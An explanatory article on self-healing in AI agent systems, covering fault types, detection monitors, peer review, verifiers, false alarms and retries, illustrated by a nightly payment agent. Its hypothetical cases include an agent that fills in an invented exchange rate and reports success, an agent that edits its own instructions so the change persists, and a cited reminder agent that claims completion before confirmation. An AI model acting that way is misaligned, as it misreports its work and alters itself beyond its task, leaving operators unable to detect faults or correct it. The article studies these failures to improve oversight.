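# Self-healing and autonomous recovery in AI agent systems: where automated repair helps and where it hides faults from operators

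## What self-healing means in a system of AI agents

In computing, self-healing is a system's ability to detect and repair its own faults without waiting for a person. Engineers developed the idea for servers, databases and networks in the early 2000s. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as databases, web services or a command line. A repair may be as small as retrying a failed call or as large as rewriting the agent's instructions.

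Suppose an agent prepares a company's supplier payments every night. The company pays in euros, and one invoice is for 110,000 US dollars. The tool that looks up the exchange rate times out, meaning it gives no answer within its time limit. The true rate that night is 1.10 dollars to the euro, so the company owes 100,000 euros. Without that rate, the agent has roughly six options.

| What the agent does | Payment it prepares | Status on the dashboard |
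|---|---|---|
| Retries after a minute and gets 1.100 | €100,000 | Completed |
| Asks a second provider, which gives 1.101 | €99,909 | Completed |
| Uses yesterday's rate, 1.098 | €100,182 | Completed |
| Writes a rate from the model's memory, 1.07 | €102,804 | Completed |
| Edits its own instructions to use old rates from now on | €100,182 tonight, and stale amounts every night after | Completed |
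| Stops and calls someone | None until a person replies | Failed, or waiting |

A dashboard that counts finished runs shows the first five rows identically as "completed", although they include an exactly right payment, an overpayment of 2,804 euros and a change that will remain in effect after that night. Stopping to call someone may well be the best response to an invoice of this size, but it is the only one the dashboard doesn't count as completed.

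Either the model or the orchestrator may choose among the six. The model does so by producing its next step. The orchestrator is the software around one or more agents that assigns steps, passes results on and decides what happens after an error. The difference matters to the operator, the person or team responsible for the running system (the user is whoever receives its output). An operator can read an orchestrator's rule, such as "retry twice, then stop", before anything goes wrong, but can find out what a model improvised only afterwards, by reading the trace of its steps and tool calls.

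### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect or disturbance inside a system, and a failure is a wrong or missing output. Patterson (2002) points out in *An Introduction to Dependability* that the same event can be either, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. His example is a disk that cannot read a sector. This is a failure of the disk, whose job is to deliver sectors. For an array of disks that holds a second copy of the data, it is only a fault, and if the array supplies the copy, no error reaches the operating system. Likewise, in the exchange-rate timeout, the rate service has failed, but the payment system has so far only suffered a fault. Self-healing is meant to keep that fault from causing the payment system to fail.

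*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places errors between faults and failures, and defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. Suppose the model writes an incorrect rate, 1.07, into its working notes. The notes now contain an error, but the system has not failed. A later step might compare the number with a published rate and reject it, which would prevent a failure. But if the agent divides 110,000 by 1.07 and sends the result to the bank, the error becomes a failure because its effect has reached outside the system.

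It is harder to say whether using yesterday's rate causes a failure. The company's rules may allow a day-old rate, in which case 100,182 euros is a correct payment, or there may be no written rule. Avizienis and colleagues recognize that a system can meet its written specification and still fail because the specification did not describe what people needed, and they concede that such failures "can be subjective and disputable". This problem comes up constantly with agents because so much of their specification is written in ordinary English.

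A silent failure is a wrong result delivered as if it were right, with no error signalled. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, turn the notion into a rate:

$$\text{silent failure rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect outputs returned without detection}}{\text{all completed outputs}}$$

If the payment agent completes 1,000 payments and 12 of them are wrong with nobody the wiser, the rate is 1.2%. In a benchmark, where the experimenters hold the right answers, this is simple to compute. In a live system the numerator consists of exactly the cases that nobody has found, so an operator can only estimate it, for instance by checking a random sample of payments by hand. (A warning for anyone who reads the older literature: Avizienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.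 Their name for an undetected wrong result is an "unsignaled" failure.)

### Kinds of fault

The most obvious fault is a crash, in which a component stops and whatever depends on it soon detects the failure. Other faults differ in how long they last. Patterson describes a transient fault as one that lasts a limited time and does not recur, such as brief congestion at the rate provider. A persistent fault, which he calls "permanent", remains until someone or something repairs it, as when the provider has withdrawn the service or the agent's password has expired. He places intermittent faults, which come and go, between the two.

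The first timeout looks the same in all these cases. Avizienis and colleagues note that recurrence can distinguish them, because if the error returns after the system has dealt with it, the fault is not intermittent. A retry is therefore a diagnostic test as well as a repair, but the result is lost if the system doesn't record it.

Gray failures are less visible. A component with a gray failure still responds and passes its health checks, but its work has become persistently worse. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term, which comes from distributed systems research, to networks of language-model agents. It lists possible causes, including problems in the service that runs the model, an overfull context (the text the model has in front of it), stale memory, failing tools and a change of the underlying model. Under its definition, a single wrong answer is not a gray failure,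 because a healthy agent also makes some errors. For example, the payment agent might normally misread one invoice in 500, but one in 50 after a model update. Such faults are slow to detect because each misreading looks like an ordinary error and only the error rate reveals the change.

Another category is the wrong but plausible result, which may come from a tool or from the model. It arrives on time and in the right format. An exchange rate of 1.07 dollars to the euro is believable even when it is wrong, whereas even a crude check would catch a rate of 107. This category overlaps with the others. A gray failure may consist of a long run of plausible wrong results, and a transient timeout can lead to one if the model fills in the missing value.

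Suresh Babu and Agrawal argue that different faults need different repairs, and that many systems apply the same one to everything. Waiting and retrying suits a timeout. It doesn't help when a document is out of date, because the second request fetches the same document, or when a wrong answer raised no error, because there is no failed call to repeat.

### The control loop

Machines that keep working despite faults are older than the term "self-healing", but today's agent researchers draw on a design from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a keynote address to the National Academy of Engineers at Harvard. He took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. That October IBM published a manifesto warning that computer systems were becoming too complex for people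 to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), then described systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves, with people supplying only the goals.

Their design splits each element of a system into a managed element, which does the work, and an autonomic manager, which supervises it. The manager runs a four-step loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) using a shared store of knowledge. For the payment agent, one turn of the loop might go as follows.

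1. Monitor: the manager records that a call to the rate tool has gone 30 seconds without a reply.
2. Analyse: it looks for the likely cause. The logs show that the tool answered every night this month and that two other calls to it have just failed, which points to an outage at the provider and away from a badly formed request.
3. Plan: company policy accepts a day-old rate for invoices under 10,000 euros. This invoice is larger, so the plan is one retry, then the second provider, then a call to the finance desk.
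4. Execute: the manager carries out the first step of the plan, the monitor picks up the result, and the loop starts again.

The knowledge in this case is the logs, the policy and the list of providers. All four steps use it, and an error there does more damage than an error anywhere else. If someone types 24 days instead of 24 hours in the policy, the loop will run normally but apply rates up to 24 days old. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people made in stating the goals, and they thought such mistakes would be very hard to trace.

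Their own example of self-healing is also an accounting system. It installs an upgrade of five software modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output from three of them. (In the accompanying drawing, $1,102.98 has become $102.98.) The system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then studies the logs and the dependencies among the modules, identifies which of the three caused the fault, and sends a problem ticket to a software developer, who corrects the code. The system restores the service itself but leaves the repair to a person. Kephart and Chess also describe an element that detects a poor supplier and, without attempting a diagnosis, "may simply work around the problem by finding a new supplier". Both count as self-healing, but in the second case nobody gets a ticket, so the operator may not learn of the fault.

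The industry's current usage is close to the original. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) oversees widely used software for running services in data centres. Its glossary entry *Self Healing* describes a loop that compares a system's actual state with the state its operators want and corrects any difference. For example, if a service has too few copies running, the loop starts more. This works well because a program can count copies. "The supplier received the right amount" is also a desired state, but the loop cannot measure it directly. If the monitor checks only that the rate field contains a number, a number from the model's memory passes the check, and the loop counts the difference as corrected.

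Suresh Babu and Agrawal deal with this by adding a verification step after the repair, so that their loop runs monitor, detect, diagnose, recover, verify. They write the choice of repair as a function:

$$R_t = \pi(S_t, x_t, C_t, B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the task at step $t$, $x_t$ is the signal that something is wrong (a timeout, for example), $C_t$ is the inferred class of fault, and $B_t$ is what remains of a fixed recovery budget of attempts, time and money. The policy $\pi$ maps these to one of eight actions: retry, repair, substitute, replan, refresh, escalate, degrade or terminate. They state that by self-healing they do not mean unrestricted repair. To escalate is to hand a problem to a person or to a component with more authority. Because this is one of the policy's actions, a system that calls the finance desk at the right moment is working as designed, even if the dashboard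 shows a failure.

### Repairs that end with the task and repairs that last

In the payment example, the instruction edit is a lasting repair because it changes how the system will handle later tasks. The other repairs (a retry, a second provider, yesterday's rate and the invented rate) are in-run recoveries. They affect only the task in progress, and the next day the agent looks up the rate again. On the first night, the edit yields the same 100,182 euros as a one-off use of yesterday's rate, so an auditor who compared only the payments could not tell the two apart. The payments will have diverged by the end of the month, long after the timeout that caused the edit has ended.

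Chen and colleagues build both sorts of repair into one system and run them at different speeds. In the fast part, neighbouring agents review each piece of work before anyone uses it and replace it if it scores badly. In the slow part, scores accumulate over many tasks, and an agent whose work stays poor moves from "normal" to "watched" and then to "isolated", where it gets no ordinary work. This separation is sensible because one bad output is reason enough to correct that output but far too little evidence for changing who does what from now on. The slow repair is also reversible, since the system keeps sending test work to isolated agents and readmits those that have recovered. Someone would have to build a similar way to reverse the edits to the payment agent's instructions.

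Some designs aim mainly for lasting repair. *VIGIL* (2025) describes a second program that watches an agent solely to maintain and improve it. In one example of the errors it targets, a reminder agent announces "Reminder set" before the underlying system has confirmed any reminder. *VIGIL* argues that existing agents cannot learn from such errors unless a person edits their prompts or code. That is true, but manual editing does ensure that someone knows about the change.

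The two sorts of repair can overlap. An agent that switches to the second provider for one night and records the switch in its long-term memory has made an in-run recovery with a lasting side effect.

### Why fast repair is attractive

The case for automatic repair rests on a short formula. Availability is the share of time in which a system delivers its service:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

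MTTF, the mean time to failure, is the average time the system runs before it fails. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time from a failure until service resumes. Suppose the payment system fails after every 100 hours of running and a person needs an hour to restore it. Availability is 100/101, or 99.0%, which means about 87 hours of downtime a year. Automatic repair that takes one minute raises availability to 99.98% and cuts downtime to about an hour and a half a year. If repair still took an hour, engineers would have to make failures sixty times rarer, or one every 6,000 hours, to reach the same availability.

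A joint project of Berkeley and Stanford made this argument the basis of a research programme, recovery-oriented computing, in the early 2000s. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, by Patterson, Brown and colleagues, observed that computers had become ten thousand times faster since 1982 but still crashed often enough to make people violent. The project accepted that hardware faults, software bugs and operator mistakes would happen, and concentrated on recovering quickly. Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, gives several reasons for this approach besides the arithmetic. Customers can measure repair time themselves, whereas checking a disk maker's claim of 120 years between failures takes many machines and many years. Short outages also do less harm than long ones. In April 2002, eBay had a 280-minute outage that made the news. Fox reckons that one six-minute outage a week would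 have meant the same availability, with far fewer people affected each time. Those weekly outages would total 312 minutes over a year, which is close to eBay's 280.

At the highest levels of availability, people are too slow to be involved in repairs. Fox's later summary page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, puts the best availability achieved in practice at 99.999%, by the US public telephone system. That allows five minutes of downtime a year, which one engineer would use up getting out of bed and finding a laptop. The page describes this level as out of reach if people must take part in every operational decision.

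Fox also notes with approval that fast recovery in one layer of a system can prevent a visible failure in the layer above, so the upper layer seems to fail less often. Users want this, but it also hides the fault from the people who watch the upper layer, which is the beginning of what engineers call masking.

Another weakness of the formula is the data people put into it. Avizienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service, so by their definition an outage lasts until correct service returns, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In practice, though, people measure MTTR from the moment somebody or something detects a failure. Patterson conceded in 2002 that treating a service as either up or down leaves out service that continues but performs badly. Suppose an agent that works round the clock crashes once in 100 hours, restarts within a minute, and for ten of those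 hours uses a wrong rate that nobody spots. The report will show 99.98% availability, although the agent provided correct service only about 90% of the time.

By this measure, the worst repair in the payment example can look like the best. A call to the finance desk might take an hour, which is recorded as downtime. Using a rate from the model's memory takes about a second, so the recorded repair time is several thousand times shorter. But the payment system has been failing since the money left the account, and it will keep failing until somebody asks about the 2,804 euros.

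## How faults in agents are detected

No repair in the payment example can begin until something registers a fault. A missed deadline is easy to register. An exchange rate of 1.07 from the model's memory is much harder, and if no check catches it, the repair loop never starts. The available checks range in price from a clock, which costs almost nothing, to a second model that reads every step and can cost more than the agent itself. Roughly from cheapest to dearest, they are:

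| Signal | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and probes | Crashes | Anything an agent gets wrong while running |
| Timeouts | Calls that hang or run very slowly | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Format checks | Empty or malformed results | A believable wrong number |
| Repetition and progress checks | Loops and stalled runs | Skipped steps |
| Cost and latency trends | Failing tools, runaway spending | Errors that cost no more than right answers |
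| Verifiers that apply a rule | Wrong sums, missing steps | Plausible but wrong inputs |
| Review by other models or agents | Faulty reasoning, work that strays from the task | Errors the reviewer shares or cannot check |
| Test tasks with known answers | A lasting decline in quality | A fault in one live run |

### Heartbeats, probes and gray failure

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A probe is a check that the supervising software runs on the component. A liveness probe tests whether the component works at all, and if it doesn't, the supervisor usually restarts it. A readiness probe tests whether the component can take work now, and if it can't, the supervisor sends the work elsewhere and waits. An agent whose database connection is still opening is alive but not ready, and restarting it would only make it open the connection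 again.

These signals catch crashes quickly, but the code that sends a heartbeat is often separate from the code that does the work. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, gives the example of a server whose request handler is stuck while its heartbeat module keeps running. In some of the real incidents, faults such as a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. Their heartbeats still reached the manager through the host computer, bypassing the broken connection, so the manager recorded the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

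Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one in which at least one application using a system detects a problem while the system's own observer, the part responsible for detecting faults, detects none. They call this mismatch "differential observability". The payment agent that misreads one invoice in 50 after a model update is an example. The orchestrator receives well-formed payments on time every night, while some suppliers receive the wrong amount. Each has accurate information about what it receives, but only the orchestrator can start a repair.

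The mismatch often develops in stages. At first the system tolerates small faults. Then users experience problems while the observer still reports that the system is healthy. Finally the system goes down, and the observer reports the failure too. A memory leak typically follows this pattern.

In one Azure incident, an automatic repair prolonged the failure. A storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that chose where to write data, so it kept sending data to the server until the server crashed. Each reboot made the server look healthy again without freeing any space. Eventually a failure detector registered the repeated reboots and took the server out of service. This put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. The computing side of Azure had recorded a rise in storage errors well before the storage side detected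 a problem, but it couldn't act on them.

Spare components can even make gray failures worse. If a request fans out to $m$ servers over $n$ interchangeable network switches, the chance that it crosses one particular switch is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$$

If a request goes out to 20 servers through 4 switches, the chance that it crosses any particular switch is 99.7%. One switch that silently drops packets will therefore delay almost every request, and each extra switch could develop the same fault. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several health indicators instead of a single heartbeat, sending probes that imitate what applications do, and pooling reports from many components. They add that frequent probing puts more load on a system that may already be degraded.

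### Deadlines, formats and loops

A timeout catches calls that never return. Any limit is a compromise, since a 30-second limit counts a provider that takes 35 seconds on busy nights as failed. Format checks are nearly as easy to run. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tried one that compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had deliberately corrupted the agent's material, nearly always within one step. A five-line check for runs that end in an empty step or a bare tool call caught all seven runs that had stopped without an answer. Both checks would pass an exchange rate of 1.07 even if it were wrong.

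Agents also go round in circles, and counting is enough to detect that. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, a monitoring and repair system from IBM, compute a loop index for each run:

$$L = \frac{\text{calls to a worker agent after its first call}}{\text{all calls to worker agents}}$$

If an orchestrator makes eight calls to three agents, five of the calls are repeats and the index is 0.63. But an orchestrator that correctly sends eight invoices to the same reading agent gets 0.88, so a high index indicates repetition but not necessarily a fault. ResonAct also uses the 95th percentile of step counts as an upper limit, which about one run in twenty will exceed even when every agent is healthy.

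Skipped steps barely show up in such counts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a run with a missing step looks like ordinary text and tool use. An agent that skips the check on a supplier's bank details may even run faster and cost less than usual.

Detectors can also track trends in cost and latency over many runs. ResonAct compares the average number of tool calls in the last five runs with the average over the last twenty, and tracks each tool's failure rate over its last 50 calls. It combines latency with the failure rate because a tool that fails instantly also has low latency.

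Dubey's statistical monitors learn from healthy runs what normal wording, timing and tool use look like. Across nine sets of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but never more than 20% of the cases in which the agent received the wrong document. Its performance also depended heavily on the set-up it had learned from. When Dubey calibrated it on one language model and applied it to another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.53. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recalibrating the monitor on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

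A change of model is one of the usual causes of gray failure, so the monitor becomes unreliable just when operators need it. If they recalibrate it without first identifying the healthy runs by some other means, it may learn the worse behaviour as normal.

### How ResonAct turns metrics into an intervention

At regular intervals, ResonAct applies a yes-or-no test for each type of failure, for instance whether a tool's failure rate has passed its limit. A single yes is not enough. The signal counts as stable only after $r$ positive checks in a row:

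$$S^{(k)} = \prod_{\ell=0}^{r-1} d^{(k-\ell)}$$

Here $d^{(k)}$ is 1 if check $k$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so one negative among the last $r$ checks makes the product 0. If each check had a 5% chance of a false positive and the checks were independent, requiring three positives in a row would cut that chance to 1 in 8,000. In practice, consecutive checks use much of the same recent history, so a misleading figure can easily last for three of them.

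A stable signal goes to a language model, which reads the recent messages, tool results and metrics and describes the likely pattern and the evidence for it. Chintada and colleagues treat this diagnosis as an interpretation, not proof of the cause. Either a model or a set of fixed rules then determines whether to intervene, which agent or tool to target, what strategy and wording to use, and whether to allow a retry. If there is an intervention, the prompt for the agent's next call includes guidance, such as an instruction to use another tool or to stop repeating a failed step.

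The experiments used two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, and two test systems. One system had ten agents that process sales orders, and the other was a version of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps.

| System and model | Tasks completed without ResonAct | Tasks completed with it | Faulty runs caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Granite | 80.8% | 88.0% | 69% | 54% |
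| Sales, Qwen3 | 73.7% | 83.7% | 63% | 51% |
| AppWorld, Granite | 2.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 73% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3 | 11.3% | 16.1% | 100% | 42% |

Completion rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running time rose by at most 14%. The comparison was with agents that had no repair at all, so some of the gain may come from a second try. Dubey did run that control, and a plain re-run from an earlier step rescued 16% of failed runs. The last column is more worrying because it shows that ResonAct came close to flagging every run on AppWorld with Granite, and a detector that flagged every run would also catch 100% of the faulty ones. IBM's technical preview in its commercial agent platform detects failures but does not yet intervene, and it seems right to start with detection.

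### Checking the answer itself

A verifier checks the agent's result rather than the behaviour that produced it. Dubey's verifier recomputes the agent's total from the tool results the agent received and confirms that the agent made every required call. It caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures on the same runs and flagged 11 correct ones. On 120 later runs, with the checks fixed beforehand, the verifier caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms. However, the tasks suited the verifier because each had a total to recompute and a known list of required calls.

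A verifier that only repeats the payment agent's division of 110,000 by 1.07 will find the result correct. To catch the invented rate, it must also require every figure to come from a tool result, as another of Dubey's checks does. If the provider itself returns 1.07, that check passes too, and only a second source can expose the error.

Where no rule applies, another language model can judge the run, but judges can be less accurate than expected. Dubey had planned for a judge that would catch 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge Dubey then measured, caught 55% with a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted material. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites work by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompts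 scored above 0.65 AUROC on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Newer or specialised models may do better. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that a verifier trained to recognise abnormal runs outperformed general-purpose models at that task.

People are still important for detecting faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant system in daily use. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while most of the automatic checks kept passing.

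### Review by other agents

In *MeshHeal*, the peer-review network of Chen and colleagues, one reviewer with the relevant ability scores each output from 0 to 1 in three separate calls, and the system takes the median. The system calls in a committee of two reviewers if the median is 0.40 or lower, the standard deviation of the three scores is 0.55 or higher, or the agent that produced the output is already under watch. The two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If their final average is 0.40 or lower, they draft corrections, which the system uses to make a replacement.

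The disagreement rule applies only when the three scores span almost the whole scale from 0 to 1, because three scores in that range cannot have a standard deviation above 0.577. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 bring in the committee, but 0.1, 1 and 1 do not.

Over many tasks, the same scores determine whether an agent is normal, watched or isolated. For each output, the system subtracts the agent's score from the recent average of healthy neighbours on the same kind of work, and then averages the last eight of these shortfalls to get $\bar{x}$. It compares that figure with the neighbours' own average shortfalls:

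$$z = \frac{\bar{x} - m}{\max(m - p_{25},\ 0.10)}$$

Here $m$ is the median of the neighbours' average shortfalls and $p_{25}$ is their 25th percentile, so the denominator reflects how much healthy agents vary. An agent with a $z$ of 1.2 or more is watched, and the committee must review everything it produces. It is isolated after two updates in a row at 2.0 or more. Suppose the neighbours average 0.90, their median shortfall is zero and they vary little. An agent that averages 0.78 then has a $z$ of 1.2 and is watched, while one that averages 0.60 has a $z$ of 3.0 and is isolated if its next update is also at 2.0 or more.

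After ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a recovery probe, a real task whose result the committee must review. One update below 2.0 moves the agent back to the watched state, and a later update below 1.2 returns it to the normal state. In an experiment in which two agents degraded and recovered at different times, the system isolated them after about 8 and 12 tasks on average. It readmitted each agent about 45 tasks after the agent recovered.

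Comparing agents with their peers appears to reduce detection errors. In a test with two pairs of models, the peer comparison isolated no healthy agents and missed no degraded ones. A fixed score threshold wrongly isolated all four healthy agents under one pair. A rule that accumulated each agent's own low scores wrongly isolated two healthy agents under that pair and missed a degraded one under the other.

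In the main experiment, two of six agents switched from a strong model to a very weak one halfway through. *MeshHeal* then answered 83.9% of tasks correctly, against 80.7% for *Symphony*, the best of five rival systems, which runs several plans in parallel and takes a vote. *MeshHeal* used 51,000 tokens per task, against 115,000 for *Symphony* (tokens are the word fragments by which providers meter models). In the experiment with recovering agents, the accuracies were almost equal, at 81.2% and 80.6%, but the difference in token use remained. The reduction in token use therefore looks more reliable than the gain in accuracy.

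### What benchmarks and injected faults leave out

Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing such systems. Researchers often use prompts to assign agents different specialities, such as language or arithmetic, but the prompts don't remove the agents' other abilities. In a reasoning test, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% on tasks needing abilities that its prompt described as unreliable, and 83.3% on tasks needing its assigned ones. If the router sends an arithmetic task to the language agent, the agent will usually solve it anyway, so the benchmark records a success and the routing error goes undetected.

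To make routing errors affect accuracy, the experiment used a strong model for an agent's assigned abilities and a weak one, with about a hundredth of the parameters, for everything else. It simulated gray failure in the same way. This also made the faults very easy to recognise. Reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents 0.08. A test with a somewhat stronger weak model also went well, but real degradation can be far subtler.

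With *MeshHeal*'s settings, a payment agent whose error rate rises from one misreading in 500 to one in 50 could go undetected for a long time. Even with perfect reviewers, its average score would fall only from 0.998 to 0.98, which gives a long-run $z$ of about 0.2. A single misreading in a window of eight outputs would put an agent under watch whether it was healthy or degraded.

Faults that arise naturally may also look different from injected ones. When Dubey collected 11 natural failures, the statistical monitors ranked them no better than chance and caught one of the three fabrications. That sample is small, but Dubey also tried the main monitor on failures that another research team collected. It caught fewer than 5% of them at its usual setting, partly because 61% of those runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which left little time for evidence to build up.

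Test tasks with known answers are better for detecting a slow decline. An operator could mix 100 invoices with known amounts into each week's work and raise an alarm if the agent gets two or more wrong. The degraded payment agent would trigger the alarm in about 60% of weeks and the healthy one in about 2%, so the operator would probably detect the fault within two weeks. This requires 100 extra runs a week. The tests also miss faults that affect only inputs they don't include, so the agent could misread a new invoice layout for months without failing a test.

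### The cost of false alarms

Most runs in a working system are healthy, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 runs are faulty, a detector that catches 90% of the faulty runs and raises false alarms on 5% of the healthy ones will produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
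| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. The assumed rates are not pessimistic. *MeshHeal*'s first review caught 90% of the outputs from degraded agents and flagged 5.3% of those from healthy ones. With ResonAct's rates for the sales system and Granite, the same 10,000 runs would produce about 5,400 alarms, of which 69 would be real. ResonAct's reported precision of 76% (the share of alarms that were real) comes from a test set in which about 60% of the queries were meant to provoke failures.

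A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. A second, independent detector with the same error rates would reduce the 585 alarms to 81 real ones and about 25 false ones. *MeshHeal*'s committee cleared only a third of the healthy agents' flagged outputs, whereas an independent check would have cleared 95%. Some of those outputs were wrong, since healthy agents also make mistakes, but reviewers built on the same model probably share some errors too.

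The 495 false alarms waste people's time if people handle them, and interrupt runs that were going well if repair is automatic. Fetching an exchange rate again does little harm, but undoing a step or replacing an answer can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model to predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. Whenever it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that require facts from several documents, the success rate of the agent model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% at best. Another agent model, GLM-4.7, lost at most about four percentage points.

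Better predictions would not have helped much. Agents using a third model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without interruption, 51% when the predictor chose when to interrupt, and 49% when the system interrupted just as often at random. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps. The agent often already had the right answer but abandoned it for another approach after the system undid its step. The only clear gain was on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of the time and so had few successes to lose.

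Vasudev and colleagues put the trade-off in one condition. Intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

where $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that it breaks. When 1% of runs are faulty, $d$ must be less than a ninety-ninth of $r$. If the repair rescues half of the 90 faulty runs that the detector caught, it gains 45 runs, and it does net harm once it breaks more than 45 of the 495 healthy ones, or about 9%. *MeshHeal*'s replacements might pass this test. In an audit of final answers they corrected 15 of 32 wrong ones and spoiled 1 of 32 right ones, which in this example would mean 42 runs rescued and 15 broken. With samples that small, though, one more spoiled answer would double the damage.

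Vasudev and colleagues advise running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate these rates before switching intervention on. That works for agents that fail often, but at a 1% failure rate, 100 tasks would contain about one failure, far too few to estimate $r$. Even if intervention broke no successful runs in the pilot, $d$ could still be as high as 3%, several times the limit in the example. An operator of a reliable system would need thousands of runs, or a check with almost no false alarms. Dubey's verifier flagged no correct runs, so the repairs it triggered did not break any.

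A false alarm does the most damage when it triggers a lasting repair, for instance when a program such as *VIGIL* rewrites the instructions of an agent that was working properly.

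## Retries, substitutes and replanning during a task

An alarm in the middle of a task shows that a step has gone wrong, but seldom why. The easiest response is to retry the step. This usually works if the fault was transient, and the gain over a long task can be very large.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 succeed in only 36% of runs, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Now let the system retry each failed step once. The share of runs in which every step ends up right is

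$$P = \bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds at the first attempt, $r$ is the chance that the system notices a failed step and the retry fixes it, and $n$ is the number of steps.

In the best case, the system notices every failure and the retry has the same 95% chance of success as the first attempt. Then $r$ is 0.95, each step ends up right 99.75% of the time, and $P$ rises from 36% to 95%. This takes only about one extra call per run on average.

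A persistent fault removes the whole gain, because $r$ is then 0 and $P$ stays at 36%. An error that no check catches has the same effect. Most real systems have a mixture of faults:

| Failures that the system notices and a retry can cure | $r$ | Runs with every step right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 0.855 | 86% |
| Half | 0.475 | 59% |
| None | 0 | 36% |

Extra retries hardly help in the lower rows. Where retrying can fix only half the failures, unlimited retries would raise the figure from 59% to 60%. Some of the model's own errors are probably among the failures that retrying can't fix. A model that misreads a smudged invoice gets the same image and instructions the second time, so its second reading is not independent of the first.

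### Waiting before trying again

An immediate retry often meets the same congestion that caused the first failure. Engineers therefore use exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each attempt up to some cap, and add jitter, a random element in the wait. One common rule draws the wait before retry $k$ (counting from 0) at random from the range

$$0 \le w_k \le \min(c,\; b \cdot 2^k)$$

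where $b$ is the first maximum wait and $c$ is the cap. If $b$ is one second, the fourth retry comes at a random moment within eight seconds.

The randomness matters when many agents use the same tool. Suppose 500 agents lose contact with the rate service at once. If they all wait eight seconds, they all return together and may bring the service down again. Random waits spread the calls over those eight seconds, at about 63 a second.

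Retrying doesn't help with some errors. HTTP, the protocol behind most web tools, separates client errors, which are caused by the request, from server errors. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that an unchanged request will normally fail again after a client error. It adds that the distinction is less clear in systems whose copies of the data take time to agree, since a record that is missing now may appear a moment later. The client software from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, retries only errors that are plausibly temporary. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the wait before a retry varies by error type and is shorter after a network timeout. Retrying actions with side effects, such as sending a payment, needs more care because a call that timed out may still have gone through.

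A time limit that is too short can itself cause failures. An engineer writing in the Amazon Builders' Library describes a service whose calls timed out just after each software deployment. The limit was about 20 milliseconds, which on a new server had to include the time to open a secure connection. Some requests succeeded on a retry, but the lasting fix was to open the connections before the server took traffic. The engineer suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the limit at the response time that 99.9% of calls meet. If the limit is much tighter, a small slowdown makes many calls time out and retry.

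### Retry storms

Retries at different layers of a system multiply. In an agent system, the software library inside a tool may try each call three times, the agent may use the tool three times, and the orchestrator may run the agent's step three times. Together, these limits allow up to $3^3 = 27$ calls for one exchange rate. If every call timed out after 30 seconds, the agent would spend thirteen and a half minutes without getting a result. The Amazon Builders' Library gives a five-layer example in which three attempts per layer increase the load on a failing database 243-fold.

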